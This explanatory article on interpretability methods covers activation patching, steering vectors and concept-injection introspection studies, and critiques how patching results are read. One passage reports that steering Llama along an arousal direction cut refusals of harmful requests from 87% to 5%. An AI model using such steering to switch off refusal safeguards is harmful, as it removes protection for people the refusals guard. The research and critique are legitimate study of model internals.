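# When activation patching transfers generic salience rather than specific content

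## How patching works and why a successful patch has more than one explanation

Activation patching is a technique for studying neural networks, mostly large language models. A researcher runs a model on one text and saves some of the numbers it computes on the way to its output. The researcher then runs the model on a second text and replaces the corresponding numbers with the saved ones. If the second output shifts towards the first, researchers often conclude that the saved numbers represent whatever distinguishes the two texts, such as a city or an emotion.

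Activation patching is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a trained network gets from its input to its output. Researchers change some of a model's activations and observe the effect on its output, which tests whether the model uses them. Finding that the activations correlate with a concept cannot show this. But a patch copies everything those activations hold, so the output may respond to something the researcher did not have in mind, such as a general signal that the text matters, or even to the size of the change alone. A series of experiments, mostly from 2025 and 2026, tried to distinguish these explanations.

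### Activations, patching and steering

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. The list at one layer and one token position is an *activation*. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its activations is 4,096 numbers long. Each layer adds its output to the existing list, and researchers call this running sum at each token position the *residual stream*. A component called attention lets a position take in information from earlier positions in the text, but not later ones. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and in the simplest setting it outputs the token with the highest score next.

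Patching takes two prompts and three runs. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, which presents a browser tool for newcomers to the field, use a pair of landmarks as their example. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". One run processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, the *donor*, while the researcher saves its activations. Another processes the Colosseum prompt, the *target*, to establish the normal answer. In the last run the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, and the researcher overwrites one activation:

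h_target ← h_donor

Both h's are activations at the same layer and at matching token positions. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that activation was enough, in that context, to bring about the donor's answer. In practice researchers repeat this over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts. (Many papers say "source" for the donor. A few use "source" for the run that receives the patch, so it pays to check.)

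Steering is the close relative of patching. It adds something to an activation and leaves the rest in place:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a *steering vector*, and α sets the strength and sign of the push. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) builds v in the standard way, from pairs of examples that differ in one behaviour, such as whether the response flatters the user. Raj subtracts the negative example's activation from the positive one's in each pair, then averages the differences to get v. Raj also reports the length of αv relative to a typical residual-stream activation at that layer. This ratio matters because the same α can make a small change in one model and a large one in another.

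Averaging removes whatever varies at random from pair to pair. It keeps everything that the positive examples share and the negative ones lack, which may include more than the labelled behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give an example in which the honest examples are also the formal ones, so the data fit the names "honesty" and "formality" equally well. They argue that the name applies to the direction together with the set of contrasts that produced it.

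### Repairing a run and moving a state elsewhere

Two rather different experiments go by the name of patching. One repairs a damaged run, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) set the pattern for it. The clean run processes a factual prompt normally. In the corrupted run, noise obscures the subject of the sentence, so that the model loses the fact. A further run keeps the noise but puts back one clean activation. The *indirect effect* of that activation is the probability of the correct answer after the repair minus its probability in the corrupted run. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) puts the same comparison on a percentage scale:

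100 × (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

Zero means no recovery and 100 means full recovery of the clean prediction.

A high number here shows that something in the activation matters but doesn't identify what, because the activation comes from the prompt that the researcher is repairing. It therefore has the right concept, general importance and length, and at a late layer it may also have the right answer. Any of these could explain the high number. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) so treats repair as evidence about where and when a component's contribution is needed, and adds that this "does not itself establish what state the component carries".

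The percentage can also make a patch look more successful than it is. Suppose a model must choose between two names, and we measure the right name's score minus the wrong name's. If this difference is +2 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, an intervention that only erases all information about both names brings it to 0, which is 50% recovery by the formula.

What a successful patch shows also depends on the kind of damage it repaired. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) studies ablation, in which a researcher disables a component by replacing its output. The replacement deletes information about the input, and it can also insert misleading information, which the paper calls spoofing. To separate the two effects, Li and Janson looked for the constant output that hurts the model least. A constant carries no information about the particular input, so it deletes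 as much as any other uninformative replacement. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 33.0% as much as the component's average output, and 17.7% as much as its output on some other input. Most of the damage from those three replacements was therefore due to spoofing, and a patch that repairs such a run may do little more than remove the misleading information.

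*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that restoration effects explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variance in editing success after accounting for the layer edited. This result is awkward for the idea that restoration reveals where a model stores a fact, because that location should then be a good place to rewrite the fact.

The other experiment moves a state into a different prompt, as in the Eiffel Tower example. Quirke regards this as the stronger test. To succeed, the supposed content has to keep its effect in new surroundings. For example, an activation from an addition prompt should make the model answer a subtraction prompt with the sum. But Joshi and colleagues warn against reading too much into a success. Suppose that a Colosseum activation, put into the Eiffel Tower prompt at layer 5, changes "Paris" to "Rome". That result supports a claim about what the replacement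 does under the tested conditions, but they say it does not justify the claim that layer 5 encodes location.

### Four readings of the same success

A successful patch is hard to interpret because two prompts rarely differ in only one respect. If the donor text is about rage and the model treats the target text as unremarkable, their activations may differ in the specific emotion, in how significant the text is overall, in vector length (the norm), and in the answer the model has already computed. The patch swaps all four at once, so each could explain a change in the output.

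On the *content reading*, the intervention works because it carries the specific concept under study. Researchers usually want this explanation to be the right one, and sometimes it is. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small transformers to report the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. (For N = 255 and B = 16, the digit at position 0 is 15.) They patched what the output positions read from the token for D, using donors that differed from the target in one factor at a time. When the donor had a different N or B, the models still gave the target's own answer 100% of the time. When the donor had a different D, the models gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. A general signal of importance is unlikely to produce this pattern, and so is a finished answer, since the right digit usually changes with N and B as well.

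According to the *salience reading*, the patch works by transferring a signal that many concepts share, such as relevance, arousal, anomaly or "attend here". A patch from a rage text might convey only that something emotional is happening, and the model then infers which emotion from the target text. If so, the patch has still identified a signal the model uses, but that signal isn't a representation of rage.

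On the *disturbance reading*, any change of similar size at that place would have had the same effect, whatever it carried. A textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), warns that a badly matched patch may recover the metric "for an accidental reason", which can happen when the patched state is unlike anything the model normally computes. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a short geometric proof that patching can create such a state. Suppose all the natural states of some class lie within a circle of radius r. A patched state that takes its horizontal coordinate from a natural state at the circle's rightmost point and its vertical coordinate from one at the top lies r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther out than any natural state can be. Grant and colleagues also measured such departures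 for three common methods in real models, and showed with synthetic examples that a state outside the natural range can switch on normally idle pathways and yet produce exactly the behaviour the researcher predicted. They stress that many departures are harmless. Copying an entire activation avoids the geometric problem, because the donor's state was natural where it came from, but it can still clash with the target's other activations.

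Researchers can often rule out the disturbance explanation with a *norm-matched random control*, a random direction scaled to the same length as the real intervention. This control tests whether the direction matters, but not what it means. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) measured how often Llama-3.1-8B caved, meaning that it gave way to a cue in the prompt. The rate was 0.18 without steering. Steering at layer 12 with a vector made by subtracting the base model's average activation from that of a fine-tuned version raised it to 0.87. A random direction of equal expected length left the rate at 0.18, so mere disturbance cannot explain the increase. But another vector, which captured only the effect of putting eight generic turns of dialogue before the prompt, raised the rate to 0.53. Both the fine-tuning vector and the dialogue vector came from prompts that contained no cue, so they can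 hardly have carried the content of any particular cue.

That leaves the *answer reading*, in which the activation carries the donor's finished answer rather than the concept behind it. How plausible this is depends on where the patch goes. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, patched between three-digit additions in Llama-3-8B and counted how often the target prompt produced the donor's sum. Overwriting the activation at the last token never produced that sum in layers 0 to 16 and always did in layers 17 to 32. Overwriting all the other positions produced it at a rate of about 0.99 in the early layers and about zero later. By layer 17, then, the last position holds the sum itself, and a patch there reveals nothing about how the model represents addition. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found a similar boundary for questions about weekdays, with the result appearing at the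 last token after roughly layer 18. At the final layer, any patch of the whole last-token activation will transfer the answer, because the model computes its next token directly from that activation.

### An invented example with grief and rage

The following numbers are made up, but the design resembles an experiment in *Whether, Not Which*. Keeman (2026) patched activations from rage texts into grief texts and concluded that the patch had moved a salience signal.

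A model has to pick a label for a text about a bereavement that never names an emotion. It scores "neutral" at 1.5, "grief" at 1.0 and "rage" at 0.8, so it wrongly picks "neutral". The researcher then patches in an activation from another text, the donor. The patch might carry only salience and add 1.0 to the score of every emotion label, or it might carry only content and add 1.0 to the score of the donor's own label.

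| Donor | What the patch carries | neutral | grief | rage | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | – | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | neutral |
| rage | salience | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | grief |
| rage | content | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | rage |
| grief | salience | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | grief |
| grief | content | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 | grief |

A grief donor produces the answer "grief" under both the salience reading and the content reading. A researcher who patches only between texts of the same category will see the model's answer become correct and may report that the activation carries grief, when an activation from any emotional text would have had the same effect. A rage donor distinguishes the two readings. Under the salience reading, the patch raises both "grief" and "rage" above "neutral", and the model correctly answers "grief" because the target text already favours it slightly over "rage". Under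 the content reading, the patch makes the model answer "rage". A patch whose donor belongs to a different category from the target is called a *cross-category patch*.

Real patches may well carry both generic salience and specific content, in which case the top label can mislead. If the patch from the rage text adds 1.0 to every emotion label and a further 0.1 to "rage", "grief" scores 2.0 and "rage" 1.9, so the specific content goes unnoticed. If the extra amount is 0.3 instead, "rage" comes first by 2.1 to 2.0, although salience supplied most of the increase. The 0.3 alone would have left "rage" at 1.1, well below "neutral". The scores of all the labels are therefore more informative than the top label alone.

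### Two scores for cross-category patches

Two numbers capture the difference between the readings. Both compare the patched run with the unpatched run over many cross-category pairs:

content transfer = rate of the donor's label when patched − rate of the donor's label when unpatched

generic gain = rate of the target's correct label when patched − rate of the target's correct label when unpatched

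In the table, the rage patch that carries salience has a content transfer of 0 and a generic gain of 1. These scores are reversed for the rage patch that carries content. On same-category pairs, the donor's label is the same as the target's correct label, so the two scores are always equal and comparing them doesn't show whether the patch carries salience or content.

Grant and colleagues describe a similar established measure, *interchange intervention accuracy*, which is the rate at which the patched model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. Content transfer also subtracts the rate at which the unpatched model gives that answer. If a model already labels a fifth of the grief texts "rage" without the patch, the patch should get no credit for those.

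Darade and Thorat reported how often patched outputs matched the donor's answer and how often they matched the target's own. When they patched only layer 1, with donors that differed in D, 67.63% of the outputs matched the donor's answer and 25.11% matched the target's. The remaining 7% or so matched neither, and one score alone would not show this. When they patched every layer, content transfer was nearly 100 percentage points and generic gain was −100. However, generic gain could not rise above zero because they had kept only targets that the model already answered correctly. A test for salience needs targets that the unpatched model sometimes gets wrong, like the bereavement text above.

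The scores also don't separate all four readings. Content and a finished answer both raise content transfer, and telling them apart requires a patch at a layer or position where the model has not yet formed its answer. Salience and disturbance can both raise generic gain. A *neutral donor*, which is a text with no emotion in it, helps distinguish them. If its activation improves the labelling of grief texts as much as activation from a rage text does, the improvement is not due to emotional salience.

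## Emotion patches that help whichever emotion they come from

The example of grief and rage simplified one experiment from a larger study of emotion in language models by Keeman, a clinical psychologist. The study mainly examined the role of emotion words. Other researchers had found activations that track emotions, but their texts usually named the emotion ("I was devastated"), so the models may have reacted to the word rather than the situation. Keeman wrote texts without emotion words and repeated the earlier tests on them. In the patching test, activations from a text about one emotion appeared to help a model label a text about another.

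### The patching experiment behind it

Keeman took the design from *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), in which Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked ten models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, to name the emotion in short accounts of real events. Each account described an event that had made its writer feel one of 13 emotions, including "neutral". The prompt gave two worked examples, such as "My dog died last week" with the answer "sadness", then the new text, and ended with "Answer:", so the model's next token was its label. The models matched the writer's label in only about 40% of cases or somewhat more, though people find this task hard too. Tak and colleagues kept the texts that a model labelled correctly, at least 2,700 of them.

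They then replaced the activation at the last token with the activation from a text that had a different label. A patch succeeded only if the model's answer changed to the donor text's label. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, patching the residual stream never succeeded in the early layers and usually succeeded from about layer 10 onwards. Patching only what the attention components added to the last token worked mainly in layers 9 to 11, and Tak and colleagues suggest that attention collects emotional information from the text there. As a control, they asked the model for the first word of the text instead of the emotion. The final layers mattered most for that question, so layers 9 to 11 are not simply where the model settles on any one-word answer.

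Generic salience can't explain these successes. A patch that conveyed only "this is emotional" would not change the label of a text already correctly labelled "grief", and Tak and colleagues would have counted that as a failure. Of the two scores defined earlier, they measured only content transfer.

It is harder to tell content from a finished answer here. Tak and colleagues call success in the final layers "naturally an expected behavior", because by then the residual stream at the last token holds most of what determines the output. Their residual-stream results also make the switch look slightly earlier than it is, because they overwrote five consecutive layers at a time and reported the middle one. When a patch overwrites the last token's whole activation at layers 8 to 12, only the copy at layer 12 affects the output, since it replaces the effects of the other four. The result for "layer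 10" is therefore a result for layer 12 of 16. The attention patches are better evidence of content, because they leave the rest of the target's activation in place, but attention might have picked up the emotion word itself from the donor text, which was Keeman's objection.

### Texts that never name the emotion

For comparison with the earlier work, Keeman took 80 texts with explicit emotion words from the same collection that Tak and colleagues had used. There were ten for each of eight emotions: rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. The new material consisted of 96 vignettes that convey the same emotions through events and behaviour alone. One grief vignette describes a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched and a photograph beside a small urn. Each emotion appears in three kinds of situation, with four vignettes for each, so that a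 model can't identify grief just by noticing that somebody has died. Keeman also wrote 96 neutral texts on the same topics. (No independent panel checked that readers feel the intended emotions.)

The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Keeman trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, and scored them by AUROC. For a probe that separates emotional from neutral texts, AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random emotional text above a random neutral one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

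On the keyword-free texts, the probes that separated emotional from neutral texts scored 0.999 to 1.000 in all six models, reaching this level within the first 9 to 38% of the layers. The probes for the eight emotions scored 0.933 to 0.989, compared with 0.999 to 1.000 on the texts with emotion words. The drop was largest in the 1B models and smallest in Gemma. Keeman concluded that models first detect that a text is emotional, whatever its wording, and identify the specific emotion through a separate process that works better with keywords.

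The emotional vignettes may also have been more vivid than the neutral texts. To test whether vividness explained the results, Keeman wrote another 24 texts that were vivid but unemotional, about subjects such as watchmaking, tidal flats and canal locks. A probe trained on Llama-1B Instruct classified none of them as emotional. It gave them an average probability of 0.040 of being emotional, with the highest, 0.34, for a description of a salt flat. The same probe gave the emotional vignettes 0.999, although it had trained on those. Vividness is therefore an unlikely explanation for the near-perfect detection.

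The case for two separate processes is weaker. Distinguishing eight emotions is harder than distinguishing two classes, and the eight-way probes were trained on only 12 keyword-free texts per emotion, so we would expect them to do somewhat worse even if the model had a single process. They still did very well, although Keeman compares their AUROC scores with a chance level of 12.5%, which applies to accuracy, when chance for AUROC is 0.5. Probes trained on the keyword-rich texts also worked on the keyword-free ones, scoring 0.809 to 0.943, and probes trained on the keyword-free texts scored 0.924 to 0.961 on the keyword-rich ones.

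A linear probe can identify the specific emotion almost perfectly from the activations of a keyword-rich text, and a patch copies all of that information into the target. If the patch conveys only salience, then the model does not use the information about which emotion it is. That is possible, since a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, but it would take good evidence to establish.

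### Patching rage into grief

Keeman patched at the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer". In some patches, the source and target texts came from the same set. In others, Keeman took an activation from a keyword-rich text and put it into the run on a keyword-free one, either for the same emotion or for a different one. The success rates for three of the six models are below, with the best layer for each condition in brackets.

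| Model | Keyword-rich to keyword-rich | Keyword-free to keyword-free | Rich to free, same emotion | Rich to free, different emotion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-1B Instruct (16 layers) | 75.0% (11) | 44.6% (12) | 87.5% (11) | 100% (9) |
| Llama-8B Instruct (32 layers) | 87.5% (26) | 50.0% (19) | 87.5% (26) | 100% (26) |
| Gemma-9B base (42 layers) | 87.5% (38) | 62.5% (26) | 87.5% (26) | 100% (26) |

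The last two columns are based on 8 and 17 pairs of texts. Keeman was struck that patches from a different emotion did better than patches from the same one. If the activation carried "rage", it should interfere with a grief text. Keeman inferred that it instead carries an "affective salience signal", which marks the content as emotionally significant, and that the model identifies the emotion from the target text.

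The inference depends on what counted as a success. Keeman defines it, both in the description of the method and in the caption to the results, as a shift of the model's prediction towards the donor's emotion. But the interpretation requires the model to have given the target's emotion. For patches between texts about the same emotion the two definitions agree. For a rage patch in a grief text they are opposites:

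- If success meant the donor's label, the model answered "rage" to a grief text in all 17 cases. That would be perfect transfer of content or of a finished answer, and it would refute the idea that the patch conveys only salience.
- If success meant the target's label, the model answered "grief" every time. That would fit the salience reading, but only if the model had got some of these texts wrong without the patch. When the model is already right, a patch that does nothing at all also scores 100%.
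- "Towards" could also mean that the donor's label gained some score without coming first. Many patches would pass such a test, and the 12.5% chance level that Keeman uses for the patching results would be far too low.

The paper does not make clear which rule produced the percentages. Keeman describes the code and data as public, so someone could find out by rerunning the experiment and counting how often the model gave the donor's label, the target's label or some other label, before and after each patch. Tak and colleagues reported similar counts for 200 pairs in Llama 3.2 1B, separating unchanged labels, successful transfers and other changes. They noticed that some of the other changes were to emotions similar to the donor's.

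### Evidence that the patches carried the answer

A rate of 44.6% is 25 out of 56, and 56 is the number of ways to choose a donor emotion and a different target emotion from eight (8 × 7). Keeman's confidence intervals for patches within a set also match 56 pairs. So these patches probably went between different emotions, as they did in the earlier experiment. If a patch counted as successful when it produced the donor's label, the patches transferred a specific emotion, or at least its name, in 75 to 87.5% of cases for keyword-rich texts and 44.6 to 62.5% for keyword-free ones.

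If the patch carries the donor's answer, that would then explain the whole table. The success rate is between 75% and 100% in every column with keyword-rich donors and much lower in the one column with keyword-free donors, and a model more easily finds the right label for "I was devastated" than for an untouched plate. Salience explains the low column less well. Those donors were emotional too, and the probes detected this almost perfectly, so they should have supplied plenty of salience.

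The layer evidence supports the same conclusion. In Llama-8B, the cross-set patches worked best at layer 26 of 32, well after the point where Yan's patches began to carry finished sums. Emotion labels may form at a different depth, but a last-token patch this late probably carries the donor's answer with it. To answer "grief" after such a patch, the model would have to extract the emotion from the target text again in the six remaining layers. Tak and colleagues found that in Llama 3.2 1B, disabling a whole attention layer at every token has very little effect on the label if the layer comes after the critical point.

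Keeman's account is more plausible for Llama-1B, where patches from a different emotion worked best at layer 9, early enough for layers 10 and 11 to bring in information from the target text. Keeman also found that disabling any one of 12 attention layers in Llama-1B Instruct reduced accuracy by more than 20% on texts without emotion words, while only one layer had that effect on keyword-rich texts. The model may therefore keep processing keyword-free texts for longer. But if the model overrides an early patch, it would produce the same correct answers without any salience signal, and the earlier experiment found no effect from patches in early layers.

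### One failure in 25 patches

Even if success did mean the target's label, the argument would rest on a single failure. Same-emotion patches succeeded on seven of eight pairs (87.5%), and different-emotion patches succeeded on all 17. If the two kinds of patch were equally effective and one of the 25 pairs had to fail, the chance that it would be a same-emotion pair is 8/25, or 0.32. This is also the p-value from Fisher's exact test, so the difference is no evidence that different-emotion patches work better.

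The three models show the same rates, and pooling them as 24 and 51 separate pairs would lower the p-value to about 0.03. However, the models probably all received the same pairs of texts, so one awkward text could cause the failure in each of them. Keeman acknowledges that the sample of eight makes the estimates imprecise. The salience interpretation requires different-emotion patches only to do equally well on the target's label, not better, but eight pairs are too few to establish that either, since the 95% interval for seven out of eight runs from 53% to 98%.

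Keeman also picked the best layer separately for each condition. The highest of 16 to 42 noisy success rates is likely to overstate the true rate, especially with only eight pairs, where a single pair changes the rate by 12.5 percentage points. In Llama-1B, this means comparing layer 11 in one condition with layer 9 in the other, and Tak and colleagues saw the label form between those layers. The two larger models don't have this mismatch, since both cross-set conditions peaked at layer 26.

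The experiment also lacks three useful comparisons. Keeman doesn't report accuracy on the same targets without a patch, so we can't tell whether the patches improved anything. Keeman also didn't test a random activation of the same size, to control for disturbance, or a neutral donor, despite having already written 96 neutral texts and 24 vivid ones. The cross-set patches could plausibly have disturbed the models because they also change the style of text. In four of the six models, activations clustered more by the set they came from than by emotion.

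The materials for a better test now exist. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) doubled the number of keyword-free vignettes to 192 and matched each to a neutral text with the same characters, setting and approximate length. In one pair, a father looks at his daughter's college fund. In the emotional version his brother has emptied it, and in the neutral version it has grown by four percent. An ordinary emotion classifier could tell the emotional texts from the neutral ones but named the right emotion for only 5.2% of the vignettes, compared with 82.5% for texts with emotion words. Keido Labs, Keeman's research group, lists an ongoing study which finds that detection and categorization occupy perpendicular directions in the residual stream. If so, a researcher could test the salience signal more directly by patching only the detection direction from a rage text, instead of copying the whole activation.

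### Removing what all emotions share

Steering makes it easier to separate a generic emotional signal from a particular emotion, since the researcher decides which difference goes into the vector. Let m_e be the average activation on texts about emotion e, m_0 the average on neutral texts, and m̄ the average of m_e over all the emotions. The usual steering vector for an emotion, which subtracts the neutral average, has two parts:

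m_e − m_0 = (m_e − m̄) + (m̄ − m_0)

The first bracket distinguishes this emotion from the others. The second is the same for every emotion and is the natural candidate for Keeman's salience signal. A rage vector that includes both might change behaviour through either one.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, avoided this by subtracting the average over emotions, so their vectors contain only the first part. They built vectors for 171 emotion words from short stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic, and removed the main directions along which the model's activations vary in unemotional text. To test the vectors, they asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. On average, steering with the "blissful" vector while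 the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

A signal that means only "this matters" can't push preferences both up and down. The blog post *Do LLMs Actually Feel Happy For You?* describes a similar check, which patches activations from two donors into the same target. The donors share a situation, but one has good news and the other has bad news. The output moved in opposite directions, as expected, in 70% of pairs for a Llama model and 84% for a Qwen model.

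Neither result requires the model to use a specific emotion such as bliss or hostility, though. Both could come from *valence*, how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, which many emotions also share. In Sofroniew and colleagues' vectors, the largest direction of variation accounted for 26% of the variance and correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness. The next accounted for 15% and correlated at 0.66 with human ratings of *arousal*, the intensity that separates outrage from nostalgia. So a patch from rage into grief could transfer negative valence, which is more specific than "something emotional", without transferring rage.

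### Steering arousal on its own

Arousal is the closest thing in psychology to a generic intensity signal, so it is a useful test case. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, built steering vectors for 27 emotions and subtracted their mean, which again removes the part they all share. They then asked the model to rate each emotion word for valence and arousal, and looked for the combination of the vectors' main directions that best predicted each rating. In Llama 3.1 8B, the predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. The arousal direction was less convincing on a larger set of 44,728 English words, where its correlation with human ratings peaked at 0.23, compared with 0.71 for valence.

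Sun and colleagues steered Llama along both directions while it answered neutral questions and continued neutral stories. A separate model then rated the emotional tone of the responses on scales from 1 to 5.

| Steering towards | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher arousal | negligible | +0.50 |
| Lower arousal | negligible | −0.16 |
| Positive valence | +0.75 | +0.49 |
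| Negative valence | −0.73 | +0.22 |

Steering can therefore change arousal with little effect on valence, but steering on valence also changes arousal. Steering towards pleasant text raised arousal about as much as steering on arousal directly. Human readers also tend to rate very pleasant or unpleasant language as more arousing. A patch that carries a particular emotion will probably also carry some arousal, so behaviour that depends on arousal may respond to donors from several emotions.

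Refusal of harmful requests seems to be such a behaviour. At the strongest setting, steering Llama toward higher arousal reduced its refusals on one benchmark from 87% to 5%, while nine random directions left refusal rates within 2 to 3 points of the baseline. Disturbance is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the strongest setting also damaged the text, and 29 to 71% of responses under arousal steering no longer resembled normal output. At less than a quarter of that strength, where such damage was rare, refusals fell only from 86.5% to 82.5%.

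It is also unclear whether the direction changes refusals *because* it represents arousal. Sun and colleagues propose that it directly favours words that begin compliant answers, such as "Here", over words that begin refusals, such as "can't". This resembles the answer reading, since the vector would be promoting output words. To test the idea, they froze the scores of 21 such words while the model wrote its response. This cut refusals from 86.5% to 26.0% without steering, and from 90.0% to 44.0% with a slight push towards low arousal. The result shows that refusals depend on these words, but it is weak evidence for Sun and colleagues' conclusion that the steering works through them. With the scores frozen, steering still raised refusals by 18 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points in the normal condition.

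### When the matching emotion gains most

Some steering studies do find effects that a shared signal can't explain. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) tests models that answer questions about pictures. It derives vectors for six emotions from images and measures how each vector affects all six labels. In Qwen3-VL, the log-probability of the matching emotion rose by 5.34 on one collection of images and 4.96 on another, while the other five fell on average. Some fall is automatic, because a gain for one label takes probability away from the rest, but a generic emotional signal should not favour the matching label. Neither random directions of the same length nor directions at right angles to the emotion vectors reproduced the pattern. The experiment also inserted the vectors at the image positions rather than at the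 last token, so they are less likely to have carried a finished answer.

Whether an effect looks specific can depend on the measure. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) reports steering experiments on empathy in three models, with separate directions for recognising a person's feelings and for resonating with them. Steering with the recognition direction changed the meaning of responses about as much as steering with random directions of equal length. Similarity to the unsteered response was 0.86, 0.78 and 0.78 in the three models, against 0.84, 0.82 and 0.79 for the random directions. The large change in meaning therefore came from disturbing the model in general. The choice of direction did affect an automated score for emotional warmth, on which only the resonance direction beat the random ones. The resonance direction raised the score for emotional reactions and lowered the score for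 interpreting the other person's feelings, whereas a general increase in empathy would have raised both. This difference between the two kinds of empathy held in two of the models, and the study does not claim it for the third, Gemma.

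## Models that notice an injected concept without knowing which one

In the emotion experiments, researchers inferred what a patch carried from how a model labelled a text. Researchers can also change a model's activations and ask the model whether it noticed anything. They can score the reply for *detection*, which means reporting that a concept was injected, and *identification*, which means naming the right concept. If the specific content of the injection drives the report, a model that detects an injection should usually identify the concept too. Frequent detection with wrong names would suggest that the report depends on something many injections have in common.

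### How concept injection works

Lindsey (2026) ran this experiment, which he calls *concept injection*, on several versions of Claude in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To build a vector for "volcanoes", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about volcanoes" and saved the activation at the last token before the reply. He then subtracted the average activation at that position over prompts about other words.

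Sofroniew and colleagues used a similar subtraction to remove what all emotions share. Here, the subtraction removes whatever the model represents for every topic, so a signal common to all injections can't simply be a component shared by all the vectors. Later layers would have to produce that signal in response to many different vectors.

The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials. It also includes a prefilled acknowledgement from the model, "Ok." The researcher then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?", and if so, what it is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues throughout the model's reply.

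A trial counts as a success only if the model replies coherently, claims to detect a thought, names the right concept, and makes the claim before mentioning the concept. Another Claude model judges the replies. The order matters because steering makes a model talk about the concept whether or not it detects anything. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like its typical "amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters, which it could have inferred from its own words.

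Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Success required both detecting the injection and identifying the concept, so the 20% doesn't show how often one occurs without the other. Lindsey considered detection the more interesting of the two, because a steered model that has said "yes" tends to mention the concept anyway. The "yes" may come from a mechanism that responds whenever activations depart from what the context would normally produce.

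The vectors do carry content that the model can use. In a different experiment, Lindsey prefilled the model's reply with an out-of-place word such as "bread" and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident, but did so less often if Lindsey had injected the "bread" vector into the preceding text. Injecting a vector for an unrelated word did not have the same effect. It is still unclear whether models also use this content when they detect an injection.

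### 821 concepts and one favourite wrong guess

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, using two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used Lindsey's 50 words and another 771 nouns at a range of layers and strengths, for a total of 61,575 trials on Qwen. Claude 3 Haiku graded the replies, and the detection rates exclude incoherent replies.

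Qwen's detection rate peaked at 53.9%, but its rate of correctly naming the concept peaked at only 13.9%. Neither model produced any false positives in trials without an injection.

When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it was usually the same one. "Apple" made up 3,542 of its 4,733 wrong guesses, or 74.8%. It was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Qwen seems to treat "apple" as a typical word, since it gives "apple" a probability of 97% when the prompt is just "Name a word." Llama gives it 0.01% on the same prompt, so Llama's apples need another explanation, which Lederman and Mahowald leave open. (Something similar happened with a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals. It sometimes claimed to detect thoughts that nobody had injected, and most often named apples and elephants.)

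Qwen's wrong guesses other than "apple" also look like defaults. Their average concreteness rating was 4.06, compared with 3.70 for the concepts Lederman and Mahowald injected, and they were more pleasant.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that a mechanism sensitive to content should produce near misses, such as "lava" for volcanoes, whereas the wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept. Their grading weakens this argument. The grader had instructions to be very lenient and to accept "cold" for snow or "animal" for deer, so it counted near misses as correct, and the remaining wrong guesses were bound to be mostly unrelated. But the leniency also makes the low naming rate of 13.9% more striking, because that figure includes near misses.

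### Putting the concept's name in the prompt

In their second experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok." with the name of the injected concept, so the transcript shows the researcher explaining the experiment and the model replying, for example, "Blood." The model can read the right name in the transcript, but it still has to decide whether a concept was injected.

At the layer where it gained most, correct naming rose from 10.5% to 30.9% in Qwen and from 4.5% to 17.1% in Llama. Detection rose by 11 to 17 percentage points in Qwen and 8 to 13 in Llama, depending on injection strength. The exact size of the detection gain is uncertain because the rates without the name ranged from 19.0% to 36.6% in this comparison, well below the peak in the first experiment.

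Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then identify it by other means, such as reading the transcript. That would explain the result, but a visible name should help under almost any theory. For example, a model with partial information about the concept could also use the name to settle on the right word.

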